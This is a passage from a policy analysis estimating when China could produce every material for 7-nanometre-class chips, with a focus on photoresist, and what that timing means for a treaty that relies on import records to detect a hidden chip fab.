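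The government has been less specific, at least in public. Its plan for electronics manufacturing from 2026 to 2030 puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first, and analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* say the chain includes materials. The numerical targets in the article are for revenue and research spending. Nikkei has reported one target for a material. According to Semafor's *China increases silicon wafer targets in global chip race* (2026), China wants domestic plants to make more than 70 percent of the advanced silicon wafers its industry uses, but the article gives no year.

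Huawei has a broader target. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, reportedly said in February 2025 that the company would work with 2,000 Chinese firms to reach 70 percent self-sufficiency across the entire supply chain by 2028, according to RUSI's *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions*. That should include materials, but the target doesn't distinguish between materials such as sulphuric acid and photoresist. China Economic Review's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap* describes AI processors that Huawei plans to release up to late 2028, but the company could meet all of those release dates with imported materials.

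Fu Zhiwei, chairman of the photoresist maker Xuzhou B&C Chemical, gave the only dated aim for a critical material. In March 2026, Fu said the company aims to put several core photoresist materials for advanced processes into volume production within five years, according to the Taiwanese business site 自由財經. "Advanced processes" could mean 7-nanometre-class chips made with ArF light or chips made with EUV. The aim doesn't include a tonnage.

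### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the work considered 2030 more realistic.

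The prototype depends on foreign parts. Its builders have salvaged components from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries and used restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. They have struggled most with the optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss.

More recent announcements have not brought the dates forward. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), published the same month, describes a prototype light source from the start-up Langdao Silex. The company claims that 90 percent of the prototype's components are domestic and promises a commercial product in three to five years. A light source is one part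 of an EUV machine, and this one performs far below what commercial production requires.

China could reach the executives' 7-nanometre goal sooner with less advanced machines. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that a Shanghai company has delivered its first five immersion machines for 28-nanometre production, which use ArF light with water under the lens, and that fabs are testing them. SMIC's method for 7 nanometres uses the same kind of light but needs much more precise alignment, so a machine that passes a 28-nanometre trial may not be accurate enough.

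An EUV machine would also give China more materials to replace. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* points out that EUV production needs its own masks, photoresists and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off a mask. Even if the prototype makes a chip in 2028, China won't become independent in materials that year, and its fabs may just be starting to need some of the most difficult ones.

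### Forecasts from outside China

Foreign forecasters often predict China's share of world production capacity, counting foreign-owned plants in China. SEMI, the trade association of equipment and materials makers, expects China's share of capacity for older chips to rise from 25 percent in 2024 to 42 percent by 2028. IDC forecast that China's share for older chips would reach nearly 40 percent by 2030, up from 30 percent in 2023. Their starting figures differ so much that they probably define older chips differently. The research firm Yole expects China to have 30 percent of contract chipmakers' capacity by 2030, up from 21 percent, according to Notebookcheck's *China's foundry capacity set to hit 30 percent by 2030*.

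*China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports an expectation that China will be 66 percent self-sufficient at advanced nodes by 2035, with imports still meeting a third of demand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks China can close the gap in making the most advanced chips by 2030, according to *China's Path to Advanced Chipmaking Machines by 2030, According to Nvidia CEO* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Nvidia loses sales in China because of American export controls, which are harder to defend if China is about to catch up anyway.

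Japanese suppliers know the materials best, but their published views include no date for Chinese self-sufficiency. Toyo Keizai, a Japanese business magazine, examined Shanghai Sinyang, which has worked on photoresist since about 2016 and received 11 million yuan in subsidies for it in 2025. Sinyang has sold some KrF resist, which is used in older processes, but the magazine doesn't yet see a threat to the Japanese companies that make EUV resist. Naoya Sawazu of the Japan-China Economic Association also thinks Chinese producers can't yet replace Japanese ones, but he warns that a supply interruption could speed up China's efforts to replace them. Any forecast for materials therefore depends partly on Japanese export policy.

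Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China's chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025) comes closest to a forecast for the whole supply chain. It calls full self-sufficiency unlikely "any time soon" and names photoresist and silicon wafers among the likely bottlenecks.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast or aim | Target year | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 chip executives (TrendForce) | March 2026 | 80% of chips; a 7-nanometre test line on domestic machines | 2030 | Their companies would benefit from state support |
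| Huawei (RUSI) | February 2025 | 70% across the supply chain | 2028 | Needs substitutes for goods it can't import |
| Xuzhou B&C (自由財經) | March 2026 | Volume production of photoresist materials for advanced processes | About 2031 | Sells photoresist |
| Chinese government (Semafor) | May 2026 | Over 70% of advanced silicon wafers | Not given | Sets industrial policy |
| Chinese government (Reuters) | December 2025 | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028; insiders say 2030 | Funds the project |
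| Langdao Silex (Jo) | October 2026 | Commercial EUV light source | 2029 to 2031 | Needs customers and funding |
| DBS (Ling and colleagues) | June 2025 | 50–60% of machines in Chinese fabs, mainly for older chips | 2030 | Recommends Chinese chip shares |
| Jensen Huang (ChinaTechNews) | September 2026 | Gap in advanced chipmaking closed | 2030 | Wants to sell to China |
| Forecast reported by Li | August 2026 | 66% of advanced-node chips | 2035 | Not stated |
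| SEMI (TrendForce) | March 2026 | 42% of world capacity for older chips | 2028 | Members sell to fabs in China |
| IDC | February 2024 | Nearly 40% of world capacity for older chips | 2030 | Sells market research |
| Yole (Notebookcheck) | 2025 | 30% of world contract chipmaking capacity | 2030 | Sells market research |
| Oxford Economics | August 2025 | Full self-sufficiency unlikely soon | Not given | Sells economic research |

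### Optimists and sceptics

Optimists can point out that experts have underestimated China before. In April 2025, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, but the Shenzhen prototype was already running. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that success was "just a question of timeline". China can study working machines, whereas ASML had to find out whether EUV was commercially possible. Huawei may not need EUV for its next chips. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that the company has filed patents on the method that produces four lines for each one printed, but says it is unclear whether this will take Huawei to the leading edge.

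Export controls may also have helped Chinese suppliers by forcing fabs to try domestic products. Fabs previously had little reason to try them and risk spoiling their wafers. Ling and colleagues argue that every wafer processed on a Chinese machine helps the manufacturer improve the machine, which makes other fabs more willing to buy it. Their argument is about machines, but the same could happen with materials. Ma (2026), in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*, cites sources at leading Chinese chipmakers who see "significant progress" in the country's potential to produce photoresist. Ma writes for the state-owned China Daily, and a claim about potential is weaker than one about production. Chen (2026), in *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan*, reports that Chinese materials companies are speeding up their investment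 in advanced products.

The sceptics' best evidence is that ASML took 18 years to get from its first working EUV prototype, in 2001, to the first commercial chips made with the technology, in 2019. If the Chinese project took half as long, counting from early 2025, it would reach commercial chips in 2034. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, notes that Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography but never mastered EUV. He also told Jo that China announced an ArF machine some years ago, and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. In the meantime, prototypes can help persuade Washington that its controls are futile or persuade officials to keep funding the project.

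Liao argues in *Inside China's Semiconductor Materials Catch-Up* that progress in materials is slower than outsiders imagine because fabs don't switch to a material just because it succeeded in a laboratory or pilot plant. One bad batch can ruin many wafers, so worry about supply alone doesn't make a fab replace a critical material. Ryu Yongwook of the National University of Singapore told DW that China is "nowhere near" chip self-sufficiency and that people often exaggerate its progress.

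The sceptics have the stronger case on commercial production, because China has a poor record of meeting its targets and the optimists have more evidence about machines than about materials. But a hidden fab doesn't have to be commercial. Ahn, one of the sceptics, thinks China could demonstrate a home-made EUV machine once, and doubts only that it can develop one for high-volume manufacturing within a decade. Ling and colleagues estimate that fewer than 50 percent of the 7-nanometre chips made in China are usable, against an industry standard above 90 percent, but China is still able to make them. The sceptics' doubts about cost and volume are therefore less reassuring for a treaty than for ASML's business.

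### The missing forecast

None of these sources predicts when China will be able to make every material for advanced logic chips. The executives' 7-nanometre line would use domestic machines, but their reported goals don't require domestic materials. Huawei's 70 percent would leave 30 percent of the supply chain foreign in 2028. Oxford Economics' "any time soon" could mean five years or twenty.

The gap probably exists partly because investors buy many of these forecasts and want to know who will win large markets. The last foreign ingredient in a photoresist might be worth a few million dollars a year, too little to move a share price. Chinese officials and companies probably know which inputs they still can't replace, but publishing the list would show foreign governments what to restrict.

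The missing date can't be worked out from the percentages either, because a national average is little guide to the last ingredient still imported or the first few tonnes made domestically. If Xuzhou B&C meets its aim in 2031 with a product good enough for 7-nanometre-class chips, even a small production line could supply the 10 tonnes of ArF photoresist that the larger hypothetical fab needs each year. Only the resist's imported ingredients, if any, would then be left to track.

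## Why the last material takes longer than the average

A fab cannot make chips if it lacks even one essential material, so China becomes fully independent only when the last material is ready. That can happen years after most of the materials are ready.

### The slowest of forty

Suppose advanced logic needs 40 inputs, and each has a 95 percent chance of being available from Chinese makers by a given year. On average 38 of the 40 will be ready, and a forecaster could fairly speak of 95 percent self-sufficiency. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 40 are ready is

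0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percent. For the whole set to have an even chance, each input would need a 98.3 percent chance of its own.

Waiting times lead to the same conclusion. Suppose ten inputs remain and each takes three years on average. Suppose also that the waits are exponential, meaning that an unfinished input is as likely to succeed next month as it was in the first month of work. With ten inputs outstanding, the first success comes after 3 ÷ 10 years on average, the next after another 3 ÷ 9, and so on. The expected wait for the last is

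3 × (1/10 + 1/9 + ... + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 8.8 years.

Five of the ten materials are ready after about two years, and nine after about six. Someone extrapolating from the first two years would expect all ten to be ready after four.

The exponential assumption is plausible for materials that go through repeated trials. If each trial takes a year and one in three succeeds, a material takes three years on average, and the last of ten takes an average of 7.7. But the gap between the average and the longest wait depends on how much the waits vary. If every material took between two and four years, with all durations in that range equally likely, the average would still be three years, but the last of ten would take an average of only 3.8.

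Chip materials seem to vary a lot. Liao sorts them into three layers. The most advanced layer includes some wet chemicals, polishing materials and gases. The hardest layer has seven groups, including some photoresists for immersion ArF machines and the best precursors, the chemicals that react to form thin films. Each group contains several products, so ten remaining inputs is a plausible round number, though not a count.

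### When inputs succeed or fail together

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that each material becomes ready independently of the others. A state programme pays for many materials at once and an embargo cuts off many at once, so materials will tend to be ready or late together. Suppose the Chinese programme is equally likely to go well or badly, and each material's chance of being ready is 99 percent if it goes well and 91 percent if it goes badly. The average is still 95 percent, but the chance that all 40 are ready is 67 percent in the good case and 2 percent in the bad one. That makes 35 percent overall, compared with 13 percent if the materials were independent.

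A shared push can also shorten the waits. If an embargo halved the average wait for all ten remaining inputs, the last would arrive after 4.4 years instead of 8.8. But the push has to speed up the slowest input too. If nine waits are halved and the tenth input still needs ten years on average, the expected wait for the full set can't be less than ten years. Money may not shorten a wait like that. The commentary on yam News points out that Chinese companies developing EUV photoresist have no EUV machine to test it on.

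### Trials, small markets and foreign ingredients

Qualification, the trials through which a fab approves a new supplier's material, is the best-documented delay. The supplier delivers samples, and the fab tests them on its own machines with its own recipes. If they pass, the fab replaces a small part of its usual supply and watches the results for a long time before ordering more. Liao writes that validation may take a year or longer for many materials, and that a fault can make the supplier start over.

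Inadequate qualification can cost a fab millions of dollars in lost wafers, according to Vazhaeparambil's *Material Qualification for Yield Improvement and Cost Saving*. At the leading edge, each new generation of chips takes hundreds of test cycles between the photoresist maker and the fab, as Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production* reports. The Japanese company JSR has been losing weeks in each cycle to shipping, so it is building a plant in Taiwan near its customer TSMC. Chinese suppliers already have their customers nearby.

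The history of Xiamen Hengkun, a Chinese company, gives a longer measure that includes development as well as trials. Hengkun chose chip materials as its new business in 2014. In 2017 Chinese fabs approved the imported materials it resold, and in 2020 its own products began to pass customers' trials, according to the trade site Laoyaoba. Its ArF photoresist was still in trials when the company applied to list its shares. TrendForce's *China Photoresist Maker Hengkun Goes Public on STAR Market with YMTC-Tied Fund* (2025) dates the listing to November 2025. Hengkun may therefore have only just been reaching the market with ArF photoresist, the type that matters most for 7-nanometre-class chips, more than a decade after it changed its business.

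Small markets add to the delay because a company must develop a speciality chemical before it can sell any, and may never sell much. Ma reports that Jiangsu Nata, one of the first Chinese producers of ArF photoresist, earned just over 10 million yuan (about $1.44 million) from it in 2024. Few private investors would pay for years of research to win sales of that size.

The state can pay instead. The third phase of China's main chip investment fund has 344 billion yuan, about $51 billion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung and SK hynix risk stacks up as China's chip suppliers* (2026). yam News reports that Shanghai and other local governments also subsidise fabs' purchases of Chinese photoresist by at least 10 percent. Worldwide photoresist sales are little more than $2 billion a year, according to the same commentary, so lack of money is unlikely to delay any single chemical for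 long once officials have noticed it. But they may not notice an obscure ingredient until a foreign seller withholds it.

Nata's revenue matters for a treaty because sales that are tiny in a company's accounts could still be large enough to supply a hidden fab. Customs data in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) show that South Korea paid an average of about $150 a kilogram for Japanese photoresist in 2018. At that price, $1.44 million buys nearly 10 tonnes, the annual need of the larger hypothetical fab. ArF photoresist probably costs much more, but at an assumed $1,000 a kilogram, the same money would still buy 1.4 tonnes, enough for a fab starting 1,000 wafers a month. Revenue doesn't show whether the product is good enough for the finest layers.

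The third source of delay, and the hardest to see in statistics, is foreign ingredients in products labelled domestic. According to yam News, Beijing Kehua makes its own resins for KrF photoresist, while Chinese makers of ArF photoresist still import some key ingredients. Subsidies for domestic purchases give suppliers a reason to label as many products as possible Chinese. A Chinese seller also may not have made the product itself. Hengkun, for example, sells imported materials alongside its own.

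Counting ingredients also lengthens the list of things that must be ready. If each of the 40 inputs had two ingredients with the same 95 percent chance, China would need 120 successes, and the probability of getting them all would be 0.95¹²⁰, or 0.2 percent. That figure exaggerates the problem, since a company that masters a product often masters its ingredients too. But China may become independent in finished materials well before it becomes independent in their ingredients. Import tracking could still work during that interval, provided that the treaty covers the ingredients.

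### Good enough for a hidden fab

An embargo changes which materials fabs will accept. Park Jae-geun, a semiconductor engineer at Hanyang University quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily, attributes the growth of Chinese suppliers to the chances domestic factories gave them rather than to overwhelmingly advanced technology. A fab that can't get its usual material will also assign engineers to adjust its process to the substitute, which it has little reason to do while the original is available.

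This pressure may already exist. A financial blog quoted by yam News claims that Japan lengthened its licence reviews for ArF photoresist from 30 to 90 days in November 2025. The claim is unconfirmed, but even a rumour of a cut-off gives Chinese fabs a reason to start trials early.

A hidden fab can lower its standards further than a commercial one because it has no customers to lose and no competitor to undercut. Its limit is yield. In the simplest model, which scatters defects at random over the wafer, the share of working chips is

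yield = e^(−A × D),

where A is the chip's area and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose half of the large processors work when the fab uses the best imported materials, as in the earlier estimate of 30 per wafer. A domestic substitute that doubles the defects cuts the yield to 25 percent, and one that quadruples them cuts it to about 6 percent.

| Fatal defects | Working processors per wafer | Yearly output at 3,000 wafers a month |
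|---|---|---|
| As with imported materials | 30 | 1,080,000 |
| Twice as many | 15 | 540,000 |
| Four times as many | 3.75 | 135,000 |
| Ten times as many | 0.06 | About 2,100 |

Even with four times the defects, the fab would make more than five times as many processors as the 25,000 OpenAI used for GPT-4. With ten times the defects, it would be nearly useless unless its designers switched to smaller chips. About 18 percent of processors a quarter of the size would still work, though the programme would need more of them and more wiring between them. A hidden fab could therefore work with fairly poor materials but not very poor ones, and an impurity that damages the machines could stop it.

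Declared fabs could also openly do much of the testing that a hidden fab would otherwise need. Once SMIC has qualified a Chinese photoresist for ordinary production, a hidden fab with the same machines could copy the recipe and skip most of the trials.

The hidden fab still needs every input, so its date is a maximum too, but over fewer and shorter waits. Take the ten inputs with an average wait of three years. If lower standards halve each wait, and the state has stockpiled enough of three inputs to last for years, the slowest of the remaining seven arrives after

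1.5 × (1/7 + 1/6 + ... + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 3.9 years.

Commercial fabs would wait 8.8 years for the full set of materials. On these assumptions, a treaty that relied on import records would lose those records about five years before China could announce that it was independent in chip materials.

### South Korea after 2019

South Korea has already tried to replace foreign chip materials under pressure. On 1 July 2019, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued a notice ending bulk licences for exports of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to clean and etch wafers; photoresist; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used in flexible displays. Exporters then needed a licence for each contract and had to report the end user and the product's specifications. A treaty body would want much the same information from sellers.

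The controls were narrower than an embargo, and the only photoresist they covered was the EUV kind. Shilov (2019) reported in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* that Japan also restored three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales that December. After 100 days of the controls, Samsung and SK hynix had had no production setbacks, according to the Korean trade paper ETNews.

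Makioka and Zhang estimated the effect by comparing Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of other products and its exports to other countries, from January 2017 to May 2021. Exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 87.9 percent in value and 97.5 percent in quantity relative to those other exports. They found no such fall for the other two materials.

Korean companies moved quickly to replace Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Paik reported in *Material company Soulbrain confident of localization with government support* that Samsung and SK hynix had been reluctant to use Korean products because of a gap in quality. One supplier rushed to finish a material at Samsung's urgent request and won approval within the year, according to Kim, Park and Moon, in *[One Year After Japan's Export Restrictions] A Wake-Up Call for Accelerated Localization*. By 2 January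 2020, six months after the notice, Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrofluoric acid of the highest purity, Moon reported in *Korea Achieves First Self-Reliance in 'Hydrofluoric Acid'*.

Kwon reports in *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?* that Japan's Morita Chemical resumed shipping high-purity hydrogen fluoride to South Korea that same month. Yet Japanese exports were still far below their old level in 2021. Analysts at Mizuho Bank judged in March 2023 that exports were unlikely to recover, because Korean chipmakers had little reason to return to imports once local suppliers matched the imports' purity.

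South Korea replaced some of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride with imports from elsewhere. Makioka and Zhang estimate that imports from the United States rose by 281.5 percent and those from Taiwan by 144.2 percent. Japan's exports to the United States nearly doubled, so some Japanese material may have reached South Korea through the United States. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) reports that, five years on, Korean companies could make the wet form, but Japanese companies still dominated the dry form that advanced processes need.

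Photoresist took much longer. Samsung was using a Korean EUV photoresist from Dongjin Semichem in mass production by December 2022, according to ETNews (2022), about three and a half years after the controls began. But Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* reports that Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell only from 88.3 percent in 2019 to 77.4 percent in 2022. SemiMedia puts the share at 65.4 percent in 2024 and says three Japanese companies held 97 percent of the EUV photoresist market.

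Some of the apparent diversification also led back to Japanese companies. Samsung turned to a Belgian photoresist supplier, a joint venture of JSR and the research institute imec. Samsung and SK hynix had invested in Inpria, an American maker of EUV photoresist, but JSR bought it in 2021, as Jang reported in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*. In September 2026, Tokyo Ohka completed a second plant in South Korea, according to Mynavi News' *東京応化工業、韓国に半導体向け高純度化学薬品工場を新設 約120億円を投資* (2026).

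South Korea's experience fits the idea that the slowest material to replace determines the total time. Companies found a substitute for one material within about half a year, but five years later most imported photoresist was still Japanese. South Korea's experience is less useful for estimating how long China would take. Korean fabs could buy elsewhere, and the pressure eased further when the Japanese ministry restored bulk licensing for all three materials on 23 March 2023. China would have fewer willing sellers and a stronger reason to finish replacing imports. But Chinese photoresist makers don't have a customer with EUV machines, as Dongjin did.

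### Early, middle and late dates

The following dates follow from stated assumptions and are not forecasts with measured odds. They count from the end of 2026 and use the same sum for the slowest of several exponential waits. They apply to 7-nanometre-class chips made with ArF light and ignore stockpiles, which would make the hidden fab's date earlier. The shorter wait ends when a material is good enough for a hidden fab, and the longer one ends when commercial fabs use it routinely.

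| Scenario | Inputs still missing | Average wait: hidden fab, commercial fabs | Hidden fab needs no imports | Full independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 1 year, 2 years | 2029 | 2031 |
| Middle | 10 | 2 years, 3 years | 2032 | 2035 |
| Late | 20 | 3 years, 5 years | 2037 | 2044 |

Chance alone could move these dates by years. In the middle scenario, the date for full independence has a standard deviation of nearly four years. Samsung took three and a half years to adopt a Korean EUV photoresist, which is close to the middle scenario's commercial wait, but Hengkun's slow progress with ArF photoresist fits the late scenario better.

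The early scenario assumes that a severe embargo speeds up China's development of all the remaining materials at once, and that Chinese chemical companies already make most of the ingredients. The clearest confirmation would be if Chinese fabs kept up their output of 7-nanometre-class chips after foreign sales of the materials to China had stopped and any likely stockpile would have run out. Chinese ingredient makers would also report regular sales to photoresist companies by about 2028.

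In the middle scenario, Japan keeps selling but makes licences slow and uncertain, so fabs qualify Chinese materials as a second source. By about 2030, at least one leading fab would use Chinese ArF photoresist in volume for its finest layers, while foreign sellers would still record deliveries of a few ingredients. Those deliveries would dwindle in the early 2030s, but chip output would not fall correspondingly.

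The late scenario assumes that trade stays fairly open and that trials often fail and start again. Chinese fabs would return to Japanese suppliers whenever licences became easier to get, and imports of ingredients would rise along with sales of Chinese photoresist. The late dates would look more likely than the middle ones if, in 2035, foreign sellers were still shipping more than a handful of different inputs to China's advanced fabs and their suppliers, and there was no sign that the buyers were just stockpiling.

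## Photoresist and its ingredients

Analysts often name photoresist as the chip material that China is furthest from supplying domestically. Chinese companies sell a fair amount of photoresist for older chips, but very little ArF photoresist, which a 7-nanometre-class fab without EUV machines needs for its finest layers. They still import some of the ingredients for their photoresist.

### How light makes the film soluble

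An advanced photoresist has four main components. The resin, a polymer, forms the film on the wafer. The photoacid generator releases acid when light strikes it, and the quencher, a base, neutralises stray acid. The solvent makes up most of the mixture and keeps it liquid until the fab has spun it onto the wafer.

The resin starts out insoluble in the alkaline developer because bulky side groups cover its acidic parts. Light by itself hardly changes this, but when a photon splits a molecule of the photoacid generator, it frees a strong acid. The fab then heats the wafer for about a minute, and the acid cuts off nearby side groups. Each cut leaves the acid intact, so one acid molecule can make many cuts. This process, called chemical amplification, lets the machine expose each wafer with much less light. The developer then washes away the film wherever enough side groups are gone.

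The acid also spreads while the wafer is hot, which blurs the pattern. The typical distance it moves is

distance = √(2 × D × t),

where D measures how fast the acid diffuses and t is the heating time. With an invented D of 1 square nanometre per second and a minute of heating, the acid moves about 11 nanometres, more than a quarter of the width of a 40-nanometre line. The quencher limits the damage by mopping up the small amounts of acid at the edges of the exposed area. But more quencher means that the film needs more light, which slows the machine. 배 (2026), in *포토레지스트 '동정신소재' 없으면 'CXMT'도 없다*, notes that an advanced photoresist has to satisfy several such requirements at once, including resolution, sensitivity, smooth line edges and few defects.

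Each wavelength needs its own resin. KrF resins usually contain benzene rings, which help the film survive etching. These rings absorb so much light at ArF's wavelength of 193 nanometres that little would reach the bottom of the film, so chemists build ArF resins from acrylates and attach cage-shaped carbon groups for strength. A company that has mastered KrF resin must therefore learn a different chemistry for ArF. In immersion machines, the photoresist's ingredients must also not leach into the water under the lens.

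### Trace metals and uneven batches

Metals get into photoresist from reaction vessels, pipes and catalysts. Metal atoms can move into the silicon and change how transistors conduct, and particles can block etching or leave a gap in a line.

Even a trace of metal in photoresist can form many particles on a wafer. A dried film 100 nanometres thick on a 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 7 milligrams. If one part per billion of that were iron, and all the iron gathered into particles 20 nanometres across, the wafer would carry roughly 200,000 particles, or more than 2,000 on each large processor. In practice, most of the atoms stay dispersed and filters catch many of the particles. But a single particle in the wrong place can ruin a processor, so photoresist makers have to purify every ingredient and keep it clean through mixing, bottling and transport.

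Differences between batches cause another kind of failure. Small changes in the length of the resin's chains, or in the proportions of its building blocks, can change the resist's sensitivity to light. Suppose a 40-nanometre line stays within 10 percent of its intended width over a 15 percent range of light doses. A batch 3 percent more sensitive than the last would then shift the width by about 4 percent, or 1.6 nanometres, which would use up much of the allowance for error in a layer made with several exposures.

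Engineers can correct for an uneven batch of photoresist by running test wafers and adjusting the exposure dose. A commercial fab would rather change supplier, but a hidden fab could accept the extra work. Metal contamination would be harder for a hidden fab to handle, because adjusting the exposure doesn't remove the metal.

### China's share by type

The China Electronic Materials Industry Association estimates that domestic producers met about 3 percent of Chinese demand for KrF photoresist and less than 1 percent for ArF in 2025, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc* (November 2026). Other sources give higher shares, mostly for the g-line and i-line types, which are exposed at longer wavelengths (436 and 365 nanometres) and used for older chips. Tom's Hardware's *China developing critical chipmaking supply chains* cites TrendForce figures for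 about the end of 2024, and CFi.CN's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026) draws on brokers' reports.

| Type | Chinese market in 2024 | Trade body's share for 2025 | Other published shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 578 million yuan | Not given | About 20% (Tom's Hardware); over 30% (CFi.CN); over 60% (yam News) |
| KrF | 2,484 million yuan | About 3% | Under 5% (Tom's Hardware, yam News) |
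| ArF, dry and immersion | 1,455 million yuan | Under 1% | Under 1% (Tom's Hardware, CFi.CN) |

The market sizes come from a Shenzhen research institute that 배 cites. The 60 percent figure includes photoresist for small wafers and undemanding chips, but yam News puts the share at only 20 to 25 percent for the better grades used on 300-millimetre wafers. The sources agree on ArF, but some may be repeating the same estimate.

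Company accounts allow a partial check of the "under 1 percent" figure. Jiangsu Nata's ArF revenue in 2024 was a little over 10 million yuan, or about 0.7 percent of the market in the table. The figure is about right if no other Chinese company sold much.

The market size also helps to estimate how much ArF photoresist China uses. At the $1,000 a kilogram assumed earlier, 1,455 million yuan (about $210 million) would buy 210 tonnes a year. It would buy 420 tonnes at $500 a kilogram and 105 at $2,000. The total of 1,000 tonnes in most of the earlier examples is probably too high, and the 200-tonne case is closer. With the smaller total, inspectors who have a fair estimate of domestic output could detect a 10-tonne diversion for longer than in the 1,000-tonne examples.

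The smaller total doesn't help inspectors who have only foreign sellers' records. One percent of 210 tonnes is about 2 tonnes, which is enough for a fab that starts 2,000 wafers a month if the photoresist works in the finest layers. China may already be close to making that much.

### What Chinese suppliers have sold

Nata has the best claim to have reached production. ECNS, a Chinese state news site, reports that Nata told reporters it maintained a stable supply of ArF photoresist in 2025. yam News calls Nata the only Chinese company to make immersion ArF photoresist in volume and supply it steadily to leading fabs. Nata's 2024 revenue doesn't show how much of its product was immersion photoresist, or whether customers used it in their finest layers.

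Another company, Hubei Dinglong, announced that its ArF and KrF photoresists had passed customers' tests and won orders from two Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that the orders were worth just over 1 million yuan, or $137,000. If the orders were entirely for ArF photoresist at $1,000 a kilogram, they would total 137 kilograms. The larger hypothetical fab would use that in five days, but a fab starting 1,000 wafers a month could run on it for seven weeks.

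The other well-known suppliers are further along with KrF. Xuzhou B&C already makes KrF photoresist in steady volume, and its five-year goal includes materials for more advanced processes, according to yam News. Beijing Kehua, a subsidiary of Shanghai's Red Avenue, also makes KrF photoresist in steady volume, at a cost 35 percent below Japanese products. Shanghai Sinyang's KrF sales are still small, and it earns most of its money from plating and cleaning liquids, according to Toyo Keizai.

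Chinese suppliers' low market shares could rise quickly once a large buyer switches. CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM memory chips, spent 1,395 million yuan on photoresist in 2025, about a fifth of the Chinese market for chip photoresist that year. Moving a tenth of that spending to Chinese KrF products would more than double what Chinese companies seem to sell in that category now. 배 cautions that CXMT doesn't publish its suppliers, so its growing purchases can't be assumed to come from Red Avenue.

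The next step for ArF is qualification. CFi.CN wrote in September 2026 that Chinese products had reached the critical stage of trials at leading fabs. Li Yang, an analyst at Sinolink Securities, told Báo Mới's source that customers usually take two to three years to test a photoresist. At that pace, trials that began in 2026 would finish in 2028 or 2029 if the products passed the first time, slightly ahead of the middle scenario above. Both sources reflect the views of brokers, who have an interest in rising share prices.

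Local governments are paying for some of the work. Shenzhen offers up to 10 million yuan for a photoresist project, roughly what Nata earned from ArF photoresist in 2024. Xiamen refunds up to 20 percent of a company's research costs, capped at 5 million yuan a year.

### Who makes the ingredients

A photoresist company can buy its resin or make it from monomers, the small molecules that link into a polymer. Japanese speciality companies are also important suppliers of photoresist ingredients. Toyo Gosei, for example, makes photoacid generators, and Osaka Organic Chemical makes monomers for ArF resins. A treaty that covered only the well-known photoresist brands would miss these suppliers.

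Chinese companies have made more progress with KrF ingredients than with ArF ingredients. yam News reports that Kehua built its own production lines in Shanghai for two kinds of resin, including polyhydroxystyrene, the usual basis of KrF photoresist. According to the same commentary, China still imports acrylic resins and high-grade photoacid generators for ArF photoresist.

Dinglong's announcement seems to contradict this. The company designed its own monomers and resins, and says it has localised the whole process from raw materials to finished photoresist. Both accounts could be true if Dinglong makes small amounts while the rest of the industry imports. But if Dinglong's claim holds for its ArF product, a supply chain without foreign ingredients already exists on a very small scale, and only its quality and volume would limit its use in a hidden fab. However, "raw materials" may not include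 the photoacid generator, and an order worth $137,000 doesn't prove the product can print the finest lines of a 7-nanometre-class chip.

To copy a foreign ingredient, a company needs to know how to make it as well as what it is. Li says Chinese companies analyse finished photoresist to work out its formula. Chemical analysis can identify the monomers and the acid generator, but it reveals much less about how the maker kept the polymer chains uniform from one batch to the next or removed the last traces of metal.

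Quantities shrink at each step down the supply chain. If the photoacid generator weighs a tenth as much as the resin, the larger fab, which uses half a tonne of resin a year, would need only 50 kilograms of generator a year, and a fab starting 1,000 wafers a month would need about 5 kilograms. Few companies outside the photoresist business have a reason to buy such a chemical, so an order would be easy to recognise if the seller reported it, but a 5-kilogram parcel would probably go unnoticed otherwise.

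### Has Japan restricted sales?

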